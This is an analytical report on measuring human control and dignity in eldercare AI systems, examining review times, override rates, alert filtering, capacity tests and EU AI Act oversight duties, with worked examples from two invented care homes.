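# Measurable indicators of human control and dignity in deployed eldercare AI systems

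## Eldercare AI, human control, dignity and what an indicator is

Eldercare AI is software used in the care of older people to monitor them, make predictions, write, talk or sort people. Care homes and home-care agencies use it to notice falls, spot illness early and draft care notes. Families and public agencies buy talking devices to keep older people company, and governments and insurers use algorithms to help decide how much care a person gets. Some of these systems learn from data, and others apply a simple rule. Operators tend to give assurances that people stay in charge and that the older person's dignity comes first. Nobody can observe either directly, so an inspector or a relative can only look at counts, such as the minutes staff spent on an alert, the recommendations they rejected, the assessments with written reasons, the times residents switched something off, the complaints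 and the gaps in the records. How much they can learn from those counts depends on what each system does, whose control is being assessed and what a count can represent.

### What the systems put out, and who acts on it

CareAI is a fall and movement monitoring product that detects a resident's movements and notifies staff. Signature HealthCARE, a nursing-home operator with 69 locations in five US states, uses it. The company's chief nursing officer, Barbara Revelette, described the arrangement at an industry conference, Skilled Nursing News reported. A "virtual sitter" in Louisville, Kentucky, watches eight to ten residents at once. When the software signals that someone is trying to get out of bed, the sitter speaks to the resident through the system or phones a nurse, who may be in Tennessee.

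Prediction of illness also ends in an alert, but one that calls for a clinical judgment. At Trilogy Health Services, another Louisville operator, about 300 residents wear a monitor on the chest. If a resident's temperature rises two degrees above their own baseline and stays there for about an hour, a nurse gets an alert, examines the resident and calls the practitioner. (As described, that is a threshold and not a learned model, which is one reason to count "other algorithms" along with AI.)

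Signature claims that falls dropped by 80% in its buildings with the system, and Trilogy claims that hospitalisations dropped by 60% with its device. Executives gave these figures at a conference, without a comparison group. Trilogy also gives the device to the residents it thinks are most likely to return to hospital, and people chosen when they are doing badly tend to improve anyway. The figures may be right, but they are weak evidence, and they don't measure who was in control.

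AI care-note tools produce text. Signature's system automatically enters activities of daily living (such as washing, dressing and eating) into the resident's record, and home-care agencies have tools that help workers record visits and complete reports. A care worker is supposed to check the text. The next shift, the doctor and the auditor act on it, often without having seen the events it describes. ConsumerAffairs, summarising a research series by the National Council on Aging, a US charity, warns that such tools can produce summaries that sound confident but are wrong.

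A companion device's output is conversation. ElliQ, for example, is a tabletop device from Intuition Robotics that starts conversations, suggests activities and gives reminders. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to older residents in 2022. The older person acts on the output and is often the only one who hears it, so no professional checks it before it affects them.

Algorithms that set care entitlements produce a score, a rank or a number of hours. Australia, for example, uses one to sort applicants for publicly funded home care into funding levels. An official or assessor receives the result, but how much they can do with it varies widely, and in some schemes the result becomes the decision.

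### Whose control, and control in what sense

In this report, human control means a person's ability to understand, refuse, change or stop what a system does, in a way that affects the outcome. In eldercare, at least three parties can hold it. The older person may be able to refuse a sensor or switch off an AI companion. The care worker may be able to dismiss an alert or correct a note. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system, rather than the provider that built it) chooses the product, sets the thresholds and can withdraw it. A regulator can compel the deployer to act.

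Residents, staff and organisations can have different degrees of control over the same system. A nurse may have full authority over every alert about a resident who never agreed to the sensor. An organisation may increase its own control at the expense of staff control by forbidding staff to silence alarms. "Humans remain in control" can therefore be true of the nurse but not of the resident, so an indicator means little unless it specifies whose control it measures.

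Research on human oversight has mostly concerned professionals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers monitor performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. The paper's examples are a radiologist, a system designer and a compliance officer. The scheme transfers well to the care worker, the deployer and the regulator, but it has no obvious place for an older person who wants the system turned off.

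A further distinction, more important for measurement, is between having control, using it, and changing the outcome by using it. A case worker who receives a calculated number of home-care hours has control if the rules let her change the number and she understands it well enough to know when she should. She uses that control when she enters a different number. She changes the outcome only if the applicant then gets different care, which will not happen if a budget rule resets the number overnight. Gaube and colleagues include this last step in their definition, judging oversight effective by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

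Operators' policies mostly concern the first step. Ryan Person, chief strategy officer of Priority Life Care, told Senior Housing News that at his company AI "informs the decisions but doesn't make care decisions". Distinctive Living keeps clinical decisions under "qualified human oversight". These sensible rules establish who is allowed to decide, but not how staff respond to alerts in practice, such as the fortieth alert of a night shift.

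People who can overrule an AI system may still accept its output without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, is the main reason people don't use the control they have. The evidence comes largely from doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez rates this evidence as limited (single studies, or designs open to other explanations) and does not give a size for the effect. Care workers are a different population with different tasks, but it would be surprising if people with less time and less clinical authority were much more resistant than physicians.

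### Two meanings of dignity

Dignity as inherent worth is the moral worth that every person is held to have equally, whatever their health, behaviour or usefulness. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) affirms it. It has no degrees and nobody can lose it, so no instrument can measure how much of it a resident has. Experienced dignity is a person's own sense of being respected. It can rise and fall within a morning, and other people can damage it. In *The Varieties of Dignity* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt similarly distinguished the worth that all human beings share from a "dignity of identity" that humiliation or illness can take away.

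*Designing for Dignity* (Joseph, 2025), an opinion article on surveillance in eldercare, describes dignity as a matter of autonomy, self-respect and freedom from unnecessary intrusion. This description does not separate a person's inherent worth from their experience of being respected, and one of the article's cases shows why the distinction is useful. In a California pilot, a fall detector in an older woman's home raised frequent false alarms, each of which could prompt an unannounced visit from social services. She felt watched and powerless, and the system was eventually switched off. The detector damaged her experience of being respected, though not her inherent worth, and asking her could have revealed that damage.

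Asking people how they feel can miss a loss of dignity, though. Someone with advanced dementia may not notice a camera in the bedroom, or may no longer object to it, so a questionnaire would find no loss. Many people would still say that the camera wrongs that person. There are therefore two kinds of evidence to look for. The first is reports of how the person feels, either from questionnaires or from a relative or care worker answering on the person's behalf (a proxy report). The second is records of whether others treated the person as someone whose consent and privacy count. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other.

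### What an indicator is

An indicator is a recorded quantity used as a sign of something that cannot be observed directly, such as human control or experienced dignity. A familiar example is the override count, the number of overrides recorded in a database. An override is a human decision to replace or reject a system's output, and readers infer human control from the count.

An inference from a count needs a denominator, the number of times the counted event could have happened. Five overrides are 50% of ten recommendations but only 0.5% of 1,000. The denominator is easy to find for overrides but not for sensor pauses. If no resident of a 60-bed home paused a sensor last month, the denominator might be 60, or it might be only the four people who knew they could.

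An indicator also needs construct validity, the degree to which it tracks what it is meant to stand for. A count can be accurate and still have very little construct validity. Rhonda Dempsey, Trilogy's chief nursing officer, told the conference, "I feel like we over document". The purpose was to satisfy any auditor who might walk in. This is understandable, but when a home documents for auditors, a thick file partly reflects how seriously the home takes audits, and an outsider cannot tell from its thickness how carefully anybody judged the case.

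Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966) sorts such measures into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what a service has in place, such as staff, equipment, rules and records. Process is what people do in giving and receiving care. Outcome is what happens to the person, which Donabedian took to include the patient's satisfaction. The six counts are spread unevenly across these three categories.

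| Count | What goes into the record | Place in the division | Whose control or experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Time a person spends examining an output before acting on it | Process | Care worker |
| Overrides | Outputs that a person replaces or rejects | Process | Care worker |
| Documented human assessments | Cases in which a named person judged the case and gave reasons | Process | Care worker or assessor |
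| Pauses | Times the older person, or someone for them, stops the system | Process | Older person |
| Complaints | Objections that the organisation registers | Outcome, heavily filtered | Older person and family |
| Audit completeness | Share of required records that exist and are usable | Structure | Deployer and regulator |

Some of these classifications are arguable. A pause button involves both structure (whether it exists) and process (whether anyone presses it). A complaint reports an outcome for the resident, but it enters the register only if the resident knew how to complain, dared to, and found someone who wrote it down. Audit completeness matters mainly because the other five counts depend on it, and because auditors need records to check that a system has stayed within its declared purpose, which is the use the home introduced it for and told residents it would be limited to.

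Four of the six are process measures. Donabedian cautioned that a process is good evidence of quality only where someone has already established that it leads to the outcome. The link between hand-washing and infection is well established, but a link between minutes of review time and harm to residents still needs to be shown.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rules as amended to 27 July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 covers deployers, and the Commission's *Article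 26* page gives the text from before the July amendments. Under that text, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keep its logs, and tell people when a system on the Act's main high-risk list makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Neither article sets a minimum review time or an expected override rate. The people the deployer assigns to oversight have the power to override or stop the system, while these two articles give the resident only information.

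An eldercare system can count as high-risk under the Act by two routes, one of which is the list in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to judge eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the allocation of scarce home-care hours as an example. On the same reading, a health insurer's tool for checking whether a claim is valid falls outside the list, although it too may affect what care a person receives. Software that summarises an interview with a benefits applicant is also exempt if the case handler was present, can check the summary, and does not treat it as decisive.

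The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, treat a system that infers early disease from a patient's gait as high-risk. Conversational companions are not high-risk in themselves, but become so if their maker intends them to infer emotions from biometric data such as the voice. Annex III has no entry for fall detection, but a fall detector or an illness predictor can still be high-risk under the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the Commission, those rules apply only if the AI is itself the product or a safety component of it, and the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment. A commentator in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* says this excludes simple medical devices that manufacturers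 may certify themselves.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a requirement that a human be involved. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the high-risk classification.

None of these duties binds a care home yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amending regulation, changed the timetable after technical standards and national authorities had fallen behind schedule. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

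### Two invented homes

Real homes rarely know how often their systems are wrong, so this example uses two invented homes, A and B, where the number of errors is known. Each has 60 residents and a system that makes 1,000 recommendations a month, such as to call the doctor, check on a resident more often at night, or let a resident sleep. In each home, 100 of these recommendations are wrong. Staff at home A catch most of the wrong ones, while staff at home B catch few.

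That comes to about 33 recommendations a day, of which three or so are wrong. A worker who accepted all of them without looking would be right 900 times out of 1,000, and on most days the system would seem to work. Suppose too that both homes bought the same software and adopted the same written policy on human oversight. The homes would then differ in what staff do with the three or so wrong recommendations a day, and in what happens to the residents concerned. A visitor who looked only at the software and the policy would miss this.

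In a real home, nobody has a list of the 100 errors. If the manager had one, she could count how many the staff caught and would need no indicator. Each count therefore raises two questions: would it differ between invented homes A and B, and could B match A's figure without catching any more errors? Even a count that does well on both questions measures only the care workers' control. Staff at A may be excellent at spotting a sensor's mistakes while half the residents would rather not have the sensor in the room.

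## Review time and alert response time

Staff at the invented homes A and B will catch the three or so wrong recommendations a day only if they look at them for long enough, so time is an obvious thing to measure. It is also easy to measure, because care software timestamps almost every action. But people use "response time" for several different intervals, and the figure for each depends on choices that are rarely reported with it.

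### Noticing, reaching and judging

Suppose a bed sensor in care home A sends an alert at 02:10:00. A care worker taps "acknowledge" on her phone at 02:10:40 and enters the resident's room at 02:13:10. At 02:15:00 she records that he was only looking for his glasses. She took 40 seconds to acknowledge the alert, another 2 minutes 30 seconds to reach him, and another 1 minute 50 seconds to assess the situation and record it.

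| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | What easily distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The system sends the alert | A worker acknowledges it | Workers who go first and tap later, or tap and never go |
| Reaching | A worker acknowledges the alert | A worker arrives at the resident | No device at the bedside to register the arrival |
| Judging | A worker arrives, or opens the output on a screen | The worker accepts it, rejects it or records a finding | Idle cut-offs, shared logins, work away from the screen |

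Staff take longer to notice an alert when there are too many alarms, and longer to reach the resident when there are too few staff at night. They spend almost no time judging an alert when they dismiss it from the corridor. A facility could have any of these problems and still report an average response time of five minutes.

The time stamps also only approximate when events happen. A worker who runs straight to the room and taps her phone afterwards gets a longer noticing time than a colleague who silences the alarm from the staff room. For a care note there is nobody to reach, so only judging time applies, from opening the draft to approving it. For an alert like Trilogy's temperature warning, the nurse does most of the judging at the bedside, and the software records little of it.

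Sometimes different organisations hold the time stamps for the same alert, and neither can compute the full response time from its own records. Signature's remote sitters notice a movement in Louisville and phone a nurse who may be in Tennessee, so the sitters' response time doesn't include how long the nurse takes to reach the resident. *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* (Groeneveld, Dekkers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in Dutch home care. A team coordinator said that when the system forwarded a notification to an outside care centre, the team could see the notification but got no feedback on what had happened.

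### How a log becomes a duration

An event log is a file in which software records each action. In *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover*, a study of nurses' logs, each entry held a time stamp, a user identifier, a patient identifier and the action. The researchers matched the entries to punch-in and punch-out records to identify each entry's shift. An analyst can calculate a duration by subtracting one time stamp from a later one.

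Single time stamps can be fairly accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers timed 101 clinic visits. For events such as check-in or a doctor logging in, the median difference between the observed and logged times was under half a minute.

Durations are hard to measure because a worker who does nothing on the screen for a minute may be reading carefully or may have left the room. Most software handles this with an idle cut-off, counting the time between two actions as work only if the gap is short enough. Suppose a worker opens a recommendation, scrolls after four seconds, reads for a minute, scrolls again and presses "accept" three seconds later. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* uses a five-minute cut-off, which would put this review at 67 seconds, whereas a five-second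 cut-off would put it at seven seconds.

A long cut-off causes the opposite error, so no single cut-off avoids both errors. If the worker opens the recommendation, spends four minutes helping a resident to the toilet, then comes back and accepts it without reading it, the five-minute rule counts those four minutes as review time.

*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies from 2019 to 2021 and found cut-offs ranging from five seconds to five minutes. Of the 58 studies that reported time in active use, only 34 explained how they had defined it. Eight of the 102 reported checking any of their measures against another source, and one of those eight compared log-in times with screen recordings. Seventeen reported that their figures probably undercounted use, for instance by missing periods of reading without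 clicks. Newer validation work may exist, but these studies provide little support for using event logs to claim, for example, that staff spent 40 seconds on each alert.

All the studies that used figures from software vendors covered only physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), mostly in outpatient clinics. The five-second rule comes from Epic, a large American vendor, and *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* applied it to more than 200,000 physicians. Such wide use makes a measure look more settled than it is, and we learn little from it about care workers who use tablets as they move around.

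A sensible definition of writing time can still leave out the time spent checking AI suggestions. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) followed 27 junior doctors at a German eye clinic, some of whom chose to use a tool that suggested sentences for discharge letters. The researchers excluded any time after the last keystroke so that a phone call with the letter still open would not count as writing. This rule also excluded any time a doctor spent reading through the letter after finishing typing.

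Doctors who used the tool went from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, while the others went from 41.8 to 44.4. These figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the letters. The researchers also counted how many rounds of review by a senior doctor each letter needed (about 1.3 on average) and found no significant difference between the groups in how that number changed. But this count doesn't measure review time, because a glance and a careful reading each count as one round. Similarly, if a care home introduced AI care notes and reported faster documentation, that wouldn't show how carefully staff read the notes.

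Shared logins cause a different error. If three night workers use one tablet under the name "night staff", the home cannot tell who reviewed what. The software may also count the time between one worker's last click and the next worker's first as review time. It is unclear how much this distorts figures from care homes.

In eldercare, the bigger problem is probably that logs miss work done away from the screen. A worker who doubts a recommendation and walks down the hall to check on the resident has done the best review available, but the log may show only two seconds. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* observed doctors in person during their shifts and used logs only for computer work done afterwards. A home could observe staff on a few shifts to find out how far its logged times differ from the time they actually spend on review.

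### The capacity test

One useful check needs no record of individual behaviour at all. It compares the hours that proper review would take with the hours that staff have:

required time = number of outputs × time for one competent review

If the required time is greater than the time available, some outputs go without a competent review, however good the home's written policy is.

If a competent review takes three minutes at both invented homes, 1,000 recommendations a month require 50 hours of review, or about an hour and 40 minutes a day. Invented home A schedules 50 hours, and invented home B schedules 20. Home B's staff can either spend 72 seconds on each recommendation or review at most 400 properly and leave 600 without a proper review. If they pick the 400 at random, those will include about 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations, so even perfect reviewers would let about 60 through.

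Review times can also vary widely around an average of three minutes. Suppose 700 of the recommendations are simple and need one minute each, 250 need six minutes, and 50 need 16. The total is still 3,000 minutes. If the staff at B spend the full minute on each simple recommendation, the entire shortage falls on the 300 harder ones, where judgment matters most. Those need 2,300 minutes, and the staff have only 500 left.

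The test's weak point is its assumption that a review takes three minutes. A manager who wants to pass can assume one minute, and B would then need less than 17 hours. A better estimate would come from giving experienced workers cases with known errors and timing those who catch them. The available hours must also include only time when workers are free to review, not time when they are answering call bells. Care workers told Groeneveld and colleagues that their organisation had enough capacity to install the monitoring system but that they lacked time during the working day to interpret its data.

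Failing the test, given a fair estimate of review time, is close to proof that review is incomplete. The staff at A could pass and still spend their 50 hours on something else, so a pass shows only that review was possible. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who signs off outputs in bulk, including insurance reviewers who approve refusals of care.

### What short and long times can show

A very short review time can show that no real review took place. If a worker approves a 200-word care note four seconds after opening it, she has not read it on that screen. This check should use the total time between opening and approval. Using active time, which excludes idle periods, would be unfair to workers because it might record a minute of quiet reading as four seconds.

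A worker who approves a note in four seconds may have written most of it herself, or may have just come from the resident's room. So a run of four-second approvals calls for checking what else she was doing. If there is no sign of a visit or an earlier reading, it is hard to call the approvals reviews.

An average review time can conceal many very short reviews. For example, a worker who accepts 900 recommendations in five seconds each and leaves the other 100 open for about 29 minutes each averages about three minutes per review. Outsiders can learn much more if a home reports the share of reviews that were shorter than some plausible minimum.

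Long times are much weaker evidence, partly because a worker can produce them by leaving a window open. People can also spend a long time checking something without checking the part that is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Looks Fine to Me*, although in programming, not care.

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each did six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a mistake that the researchers had planted. In one of these, the code failed to subtract refunds from a bill. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

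The study separates perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident people felt and how thorough they thought they had been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as inspecting code or running their own tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted mistake.

Participants often made extra checks and felt confident but still missed the mistake. In 71 usable attempts at the tasks with hidden mistakes, they fixed the mistake in 28 and missed it in 43. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 misses. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 attempts, so measuring oversight by a log of "additional checks performed" would have given a rate of 92%, when the success rate was 39%.

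The researchers also traced where the checking broke down. In 40 attempts, people examined a risk that mattered for the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the mistake. They recognised that the evidence showed a mistake in 30 attempts, but missed this in the other five even though the evidence was on the screen. They went on to fix the mistake in 26 of the 30. Two further fixes came by other routes.

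Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer figure includes the time they spent repairing the mistake, so it doesn't show that looking longer leads to finding more mistakes. Successful attempts also had a larger share of time without typing, 62% against 43%. Participants presumably spent some of that time reading and thinking, which a short idle cut-off would exclude.

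Expertise mattered too, though the groups were small. The six self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Similarly, a nurse who has known the resident for years would probably catch more mistakes in a three-minute review than a new agency worker would.

Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it is worrying for care homes, because at the invented homes nine recommendations in ten are right, so a wrong one nearly always follows a right one.

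Unlike programmers, care workers can often check directly by going to see the person concerned, but their confidence may not track their accuracy any better than programmers' does. Review time might well differ between the invented homes A and B, but B could match A's average without catching any more errors.

### Alert load and alert filtering

The capacity test also depends on the number of outputs, which can grow quickly in long-term care. Groeneveld and colleagues interviewed 22 family carers, care workers and managers at two Dutch organisations, one that already used AI lifestyle monitoring and one that had not adopted it. These systems use sensors in the home to learn a person's routine and flag departures from it. Only interviewees at the organisation with the system complained of notification overload and eight other barriers. The researchers suggest that hype may have shaped expectations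 at the other organisation, though some of the complaints may be specific to one product.

A nurse in the study described having to attend alerts that she was almost certain were false, while clients with urgent requests waited longer. The monitoring system's response times cannot show this delay, because the nurse may reach every sensor alert promptly. The delay appears in the call-bell figures, if anyone records them. The study has no alert counts or response times, so it establishes that overload happens but not how often. Interviewees were also unsure who should respond to a notification. Family, night staff and an outside centre were all involved, so each could assume that somebody else had gone.

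One remedy is to filter alerts before they reach staff. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, designed a filter for a Japanese dementia care facility and tested it on recorded video of 28 residents and four nurses over seven lunchtimes. Their software predicts from residents' movements when they are about to stand up. Fixed rules then drop alerts that are not urgent, that concern fully dependent residents with a nurse already beside them, or that no nurse could answer in time. A language model (GPT-4) ranks the remaining alerts and picks a nurse for each. In the design, a timer passes the alert to another nurse if the first does not acknowledge it.

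Compared with sending every alert to all four nurses, the filter cut the average load per nurse by 72.5%. Sending each alert to just one of the four nurses would by itself cut the average by 75%, so most of the gain may come from choosing a recipient, and much less from recognising false alarms.

Nahid and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 0.023, compared with 0.79 for the system that alerted everybody. A system that alerts every nurse to every event can hardly miss 79% of them, so these "misses" must largely concern which nurse got the alert. The results for individual nurses fit this reading, since they suggest that some alerts went to the wrong nurse but none were lost. A misdirected alert can still delay urgent help to a resident. The researchers also counted events as genuine only if staff reacted to them on the video, so the false-negative rates leave out any event the staff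 overlooked.

No nurse received a live alert in this study, so it has no data on whether anyone noticed or arrived faster. It does show how a filter could improve recorded response times without helping anybody. Suppose a care home has 100 alerts, and staff reach 80 in two minutes and 20 in eight, for an average of 3.2 minutes. If the home installs a filter that drops alerts nobody could answer in time, and those are the 20 slow ones, the average falls to two minutes even though staff move no faster and 20 residents get no visit.

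The denominator for response time should therefore include the alerts that the filter suppressed. The Japanese design makes this possible by keeping them in a separate log for later analysis. The capacity test should also count filtered recommendations. If a filter cuts B's 1,000 recommendations to 400, the home passes with its 20 hours, but only because software makes 600 decisions that staff would otherwise make, and somebody still needs to examine a sample of those.

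With remote sitters, people do the filtering. Skilled Nursing News reports that Signature has extended its monitoring technology from four buildings to 20, but the company's published claims include no response times.

Whether eight to ten residents is too many for one sitter depends on how often they move and how long each alert takes to handle. Suppose a sitter has ten residents, each of whom sets off four alerts in an eight-hour night. If each alert takes three minutes, including the phone call and the wait for a nurse to arrive, the sitter is busy for 120 of the night's 480 minutes. This easily passes the capacity test, but if the alerts come at random, about one in four will arrive while the sitter is still dealing with another resident. The share will be higher in the early morning if several people wake at once. To measure these delays, the operator would have to record how long the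 sitter took to respond to each alert and, separately, how long the resident then waited for the nurse.

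## Override rates and what they show

The override rate is the number of outputs that people rejected or replaced, divided by the number they could have rejected or replaced. It measures what people decided, whereas response times indicate at best whether they had time to judge a recommendation. The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how well people check it, so neither a rate near zero nor a higher one shows by itself whether people are judging outputs independently or rubber-stamping them.

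The override rate also depends on what a home counts as an override. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) counted every alert that staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, did not accept or acknowledge, including those they ignored (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*). A care home that counted only explicit rejections would report a lower rate for the same behaviour.

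The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) argues for treating software alerts separately from monitoring-device alarms, partly because staff respond to them differently. Suppose staff at a home override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 10%. If the home also counts 4,000 bed-sensor alarms, all of which staff routinely acknowledge, the rate drops to 2%.

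### The parts of the rate

Staff can override an output that was wrong or one that was right. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that staff override, and f the share of right outputs that staff override. Out of N outputs, e × N are wrong, and staff override e × h × N of these. The other (1 − e) × N are right, and staff override (1 − e) × f × N of these. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

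override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

At both invented homes, 100 of the 1,000 monthly recommendations are wrong, so e is 0.10. The homes differ in h and f.

| | Invented home A | Invented home B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong recommendations that staff override (h) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Share of right recommendations that staff override (f) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 80 | 10 |
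| Overrides of right recommendations | 18 | 90 |
| All overrides | 98 | 100 |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff accept | 20 | 90 |

Home B has a slightly higher override rate than Home A, but its staff correct 10 errors while Home A's staff correct 80. Home B's staff override one in ten wrong recommendations and one in ten right ones, as they would if they chose at random.

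B's residents might be better off if the staff overrode nothing. Suppose that overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to the right care, and overriding a right one always leads to the wrong care. A's residents then get the right care in 962 of 1,000 cases and B's in 820, compared with 900 if staff accepted every recommendation. This is why Gaube and colleagues want oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, as well as the risks from the AI. The mistakes are not equally serious, since an unnecessary check at night wakes a resident up, while cancelling a call to the doctor could kill one.

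The formula has three unknowns, and the home usually knows only the overall override rate. If e is 10% and the override rate is also 10%, h can be anything from 0 to 1. Staff could have overridden exactly the 100 wrong recommendations, or 100 right ones and none of the wrong ones. A manager who knows the system's error rate therefore has no reason to be reassured when staff override at the same rate.

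Very low override rates are more informative. Each corrected error requires an override, so h, the share of errors that staff catch, is at most the override rate divided by e, the system's error rate. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and staff override 2% of its output, they catch at most one error in five. This calculation needs an estimate of e, but a rough one is often enough.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, to AI advice. It separates discrimination ability (how well people tell right advice from wrong) from response bias (a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality). The usual measure of discrimination is z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is about 2.9 for home A and zero for home B.

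If a manager told staff to override whenever they were in doubt, h, f and the override rate would all rise, but staff would be no better at recognising errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy and agreement figures can hide a shift in how much evidence people want before they accept an output. Readiness to override is also not always good. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, people who are less accurate than the AI do better if they lean towards accepting its advice.

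### Why a rate rises or falls

If the override rate at invented home A falls from 9.8% to 5.9%, the manager cannot tell from the rate alone whether more or fewer errors are getting through. Before the fall, 20 errors got through each month. The supplier may have halved the number of wrong recommendations while staff stayed just as attentive. Staff then override 40 of 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of 950 right ones, 59 in all, and 10 errors get through. Alternatively, the software may be unchanged and the staff less attentive, so that they override 41 of 100 wrong recommendations and 18 of 900 right ones. That is also 59 overrides, but 59 errors now get through, nearly three times as many as before.

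A system's errors and staff's checking can decline together, because staff who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. If a system's errors halved, the number reaching residents might therefore fall by less than half, because staff might catch a smaller share of those that remain.

A rising override rate is just as ambiguous. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the warnings that matter. The rate then makes staff look more independent, when in fact the system has become worse and they have become less careful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing within its expected range, so one memorable mistake could push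 the rate up for weeks.

### Overridden medication alerts

Much of the evidence on override rates comes from software that warns prescribers about problems such as drug interactions and allergies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, all from before mid-2019. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Where researchers also judged the overrides, typically by having a pharmacist or physician compare them with guidelines and patient records, they considered between 29.4% and 100% appropriate. Each team wrote its own criteria, so differences in judging may explain some of this range.

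If an appropriate override is one that rejects a wrong output, the share of overrides that are appropriate is e × h divided by the override rate. This share is 82% at hypothetical home A and 10% at home B, so an inspector could use it to distinguish them. But reviewers who examine only overrides never see the errors that staff accepted. A home whose staff correctly overrode three recommendations a month would score 100% even if they accepted 97 wrong ones.

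Geriatric alerts, which warn about drugs that are risky for older people, are the closest to eldercare. Poly and colleagues give an override range of 2.1% to 87.1%, based on just two studies in intensive care units. In one, staff overrode 87.1% of geriatric alerts, and 57% of those overrides were appropriate. In the other, they overrode about 2% (the review's text and table differ slightly), and 14.3% of those overrides were appropriate. The 2% is odd because staff in the same study overrode every other kind of alert 84% to 97% of the time. It would be unwise to derive a normal override rate for older patients from these two studies.

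This evidence is also old, and it mostly concerns fixed rules. Newer studies of alerts have not established a normal override rate either. Al Wahsh and colleagues analysed about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert from the first half of 2023, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings. Staff overrode about 95% of the most troublesome alerts and 75% of the rest. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) about painkillers that suit some patients' genes badly. None of these figures comes from a care home.

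An override rate can depend more on the design of the alert than on the people who receive it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts led to the interception of the prescription 96.9% of the time, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0%. A hospital could make its staff look far more independent of the software by reclassifying warnings as reminders. A system that permits no override has an override rate of zero, whoever uses it.

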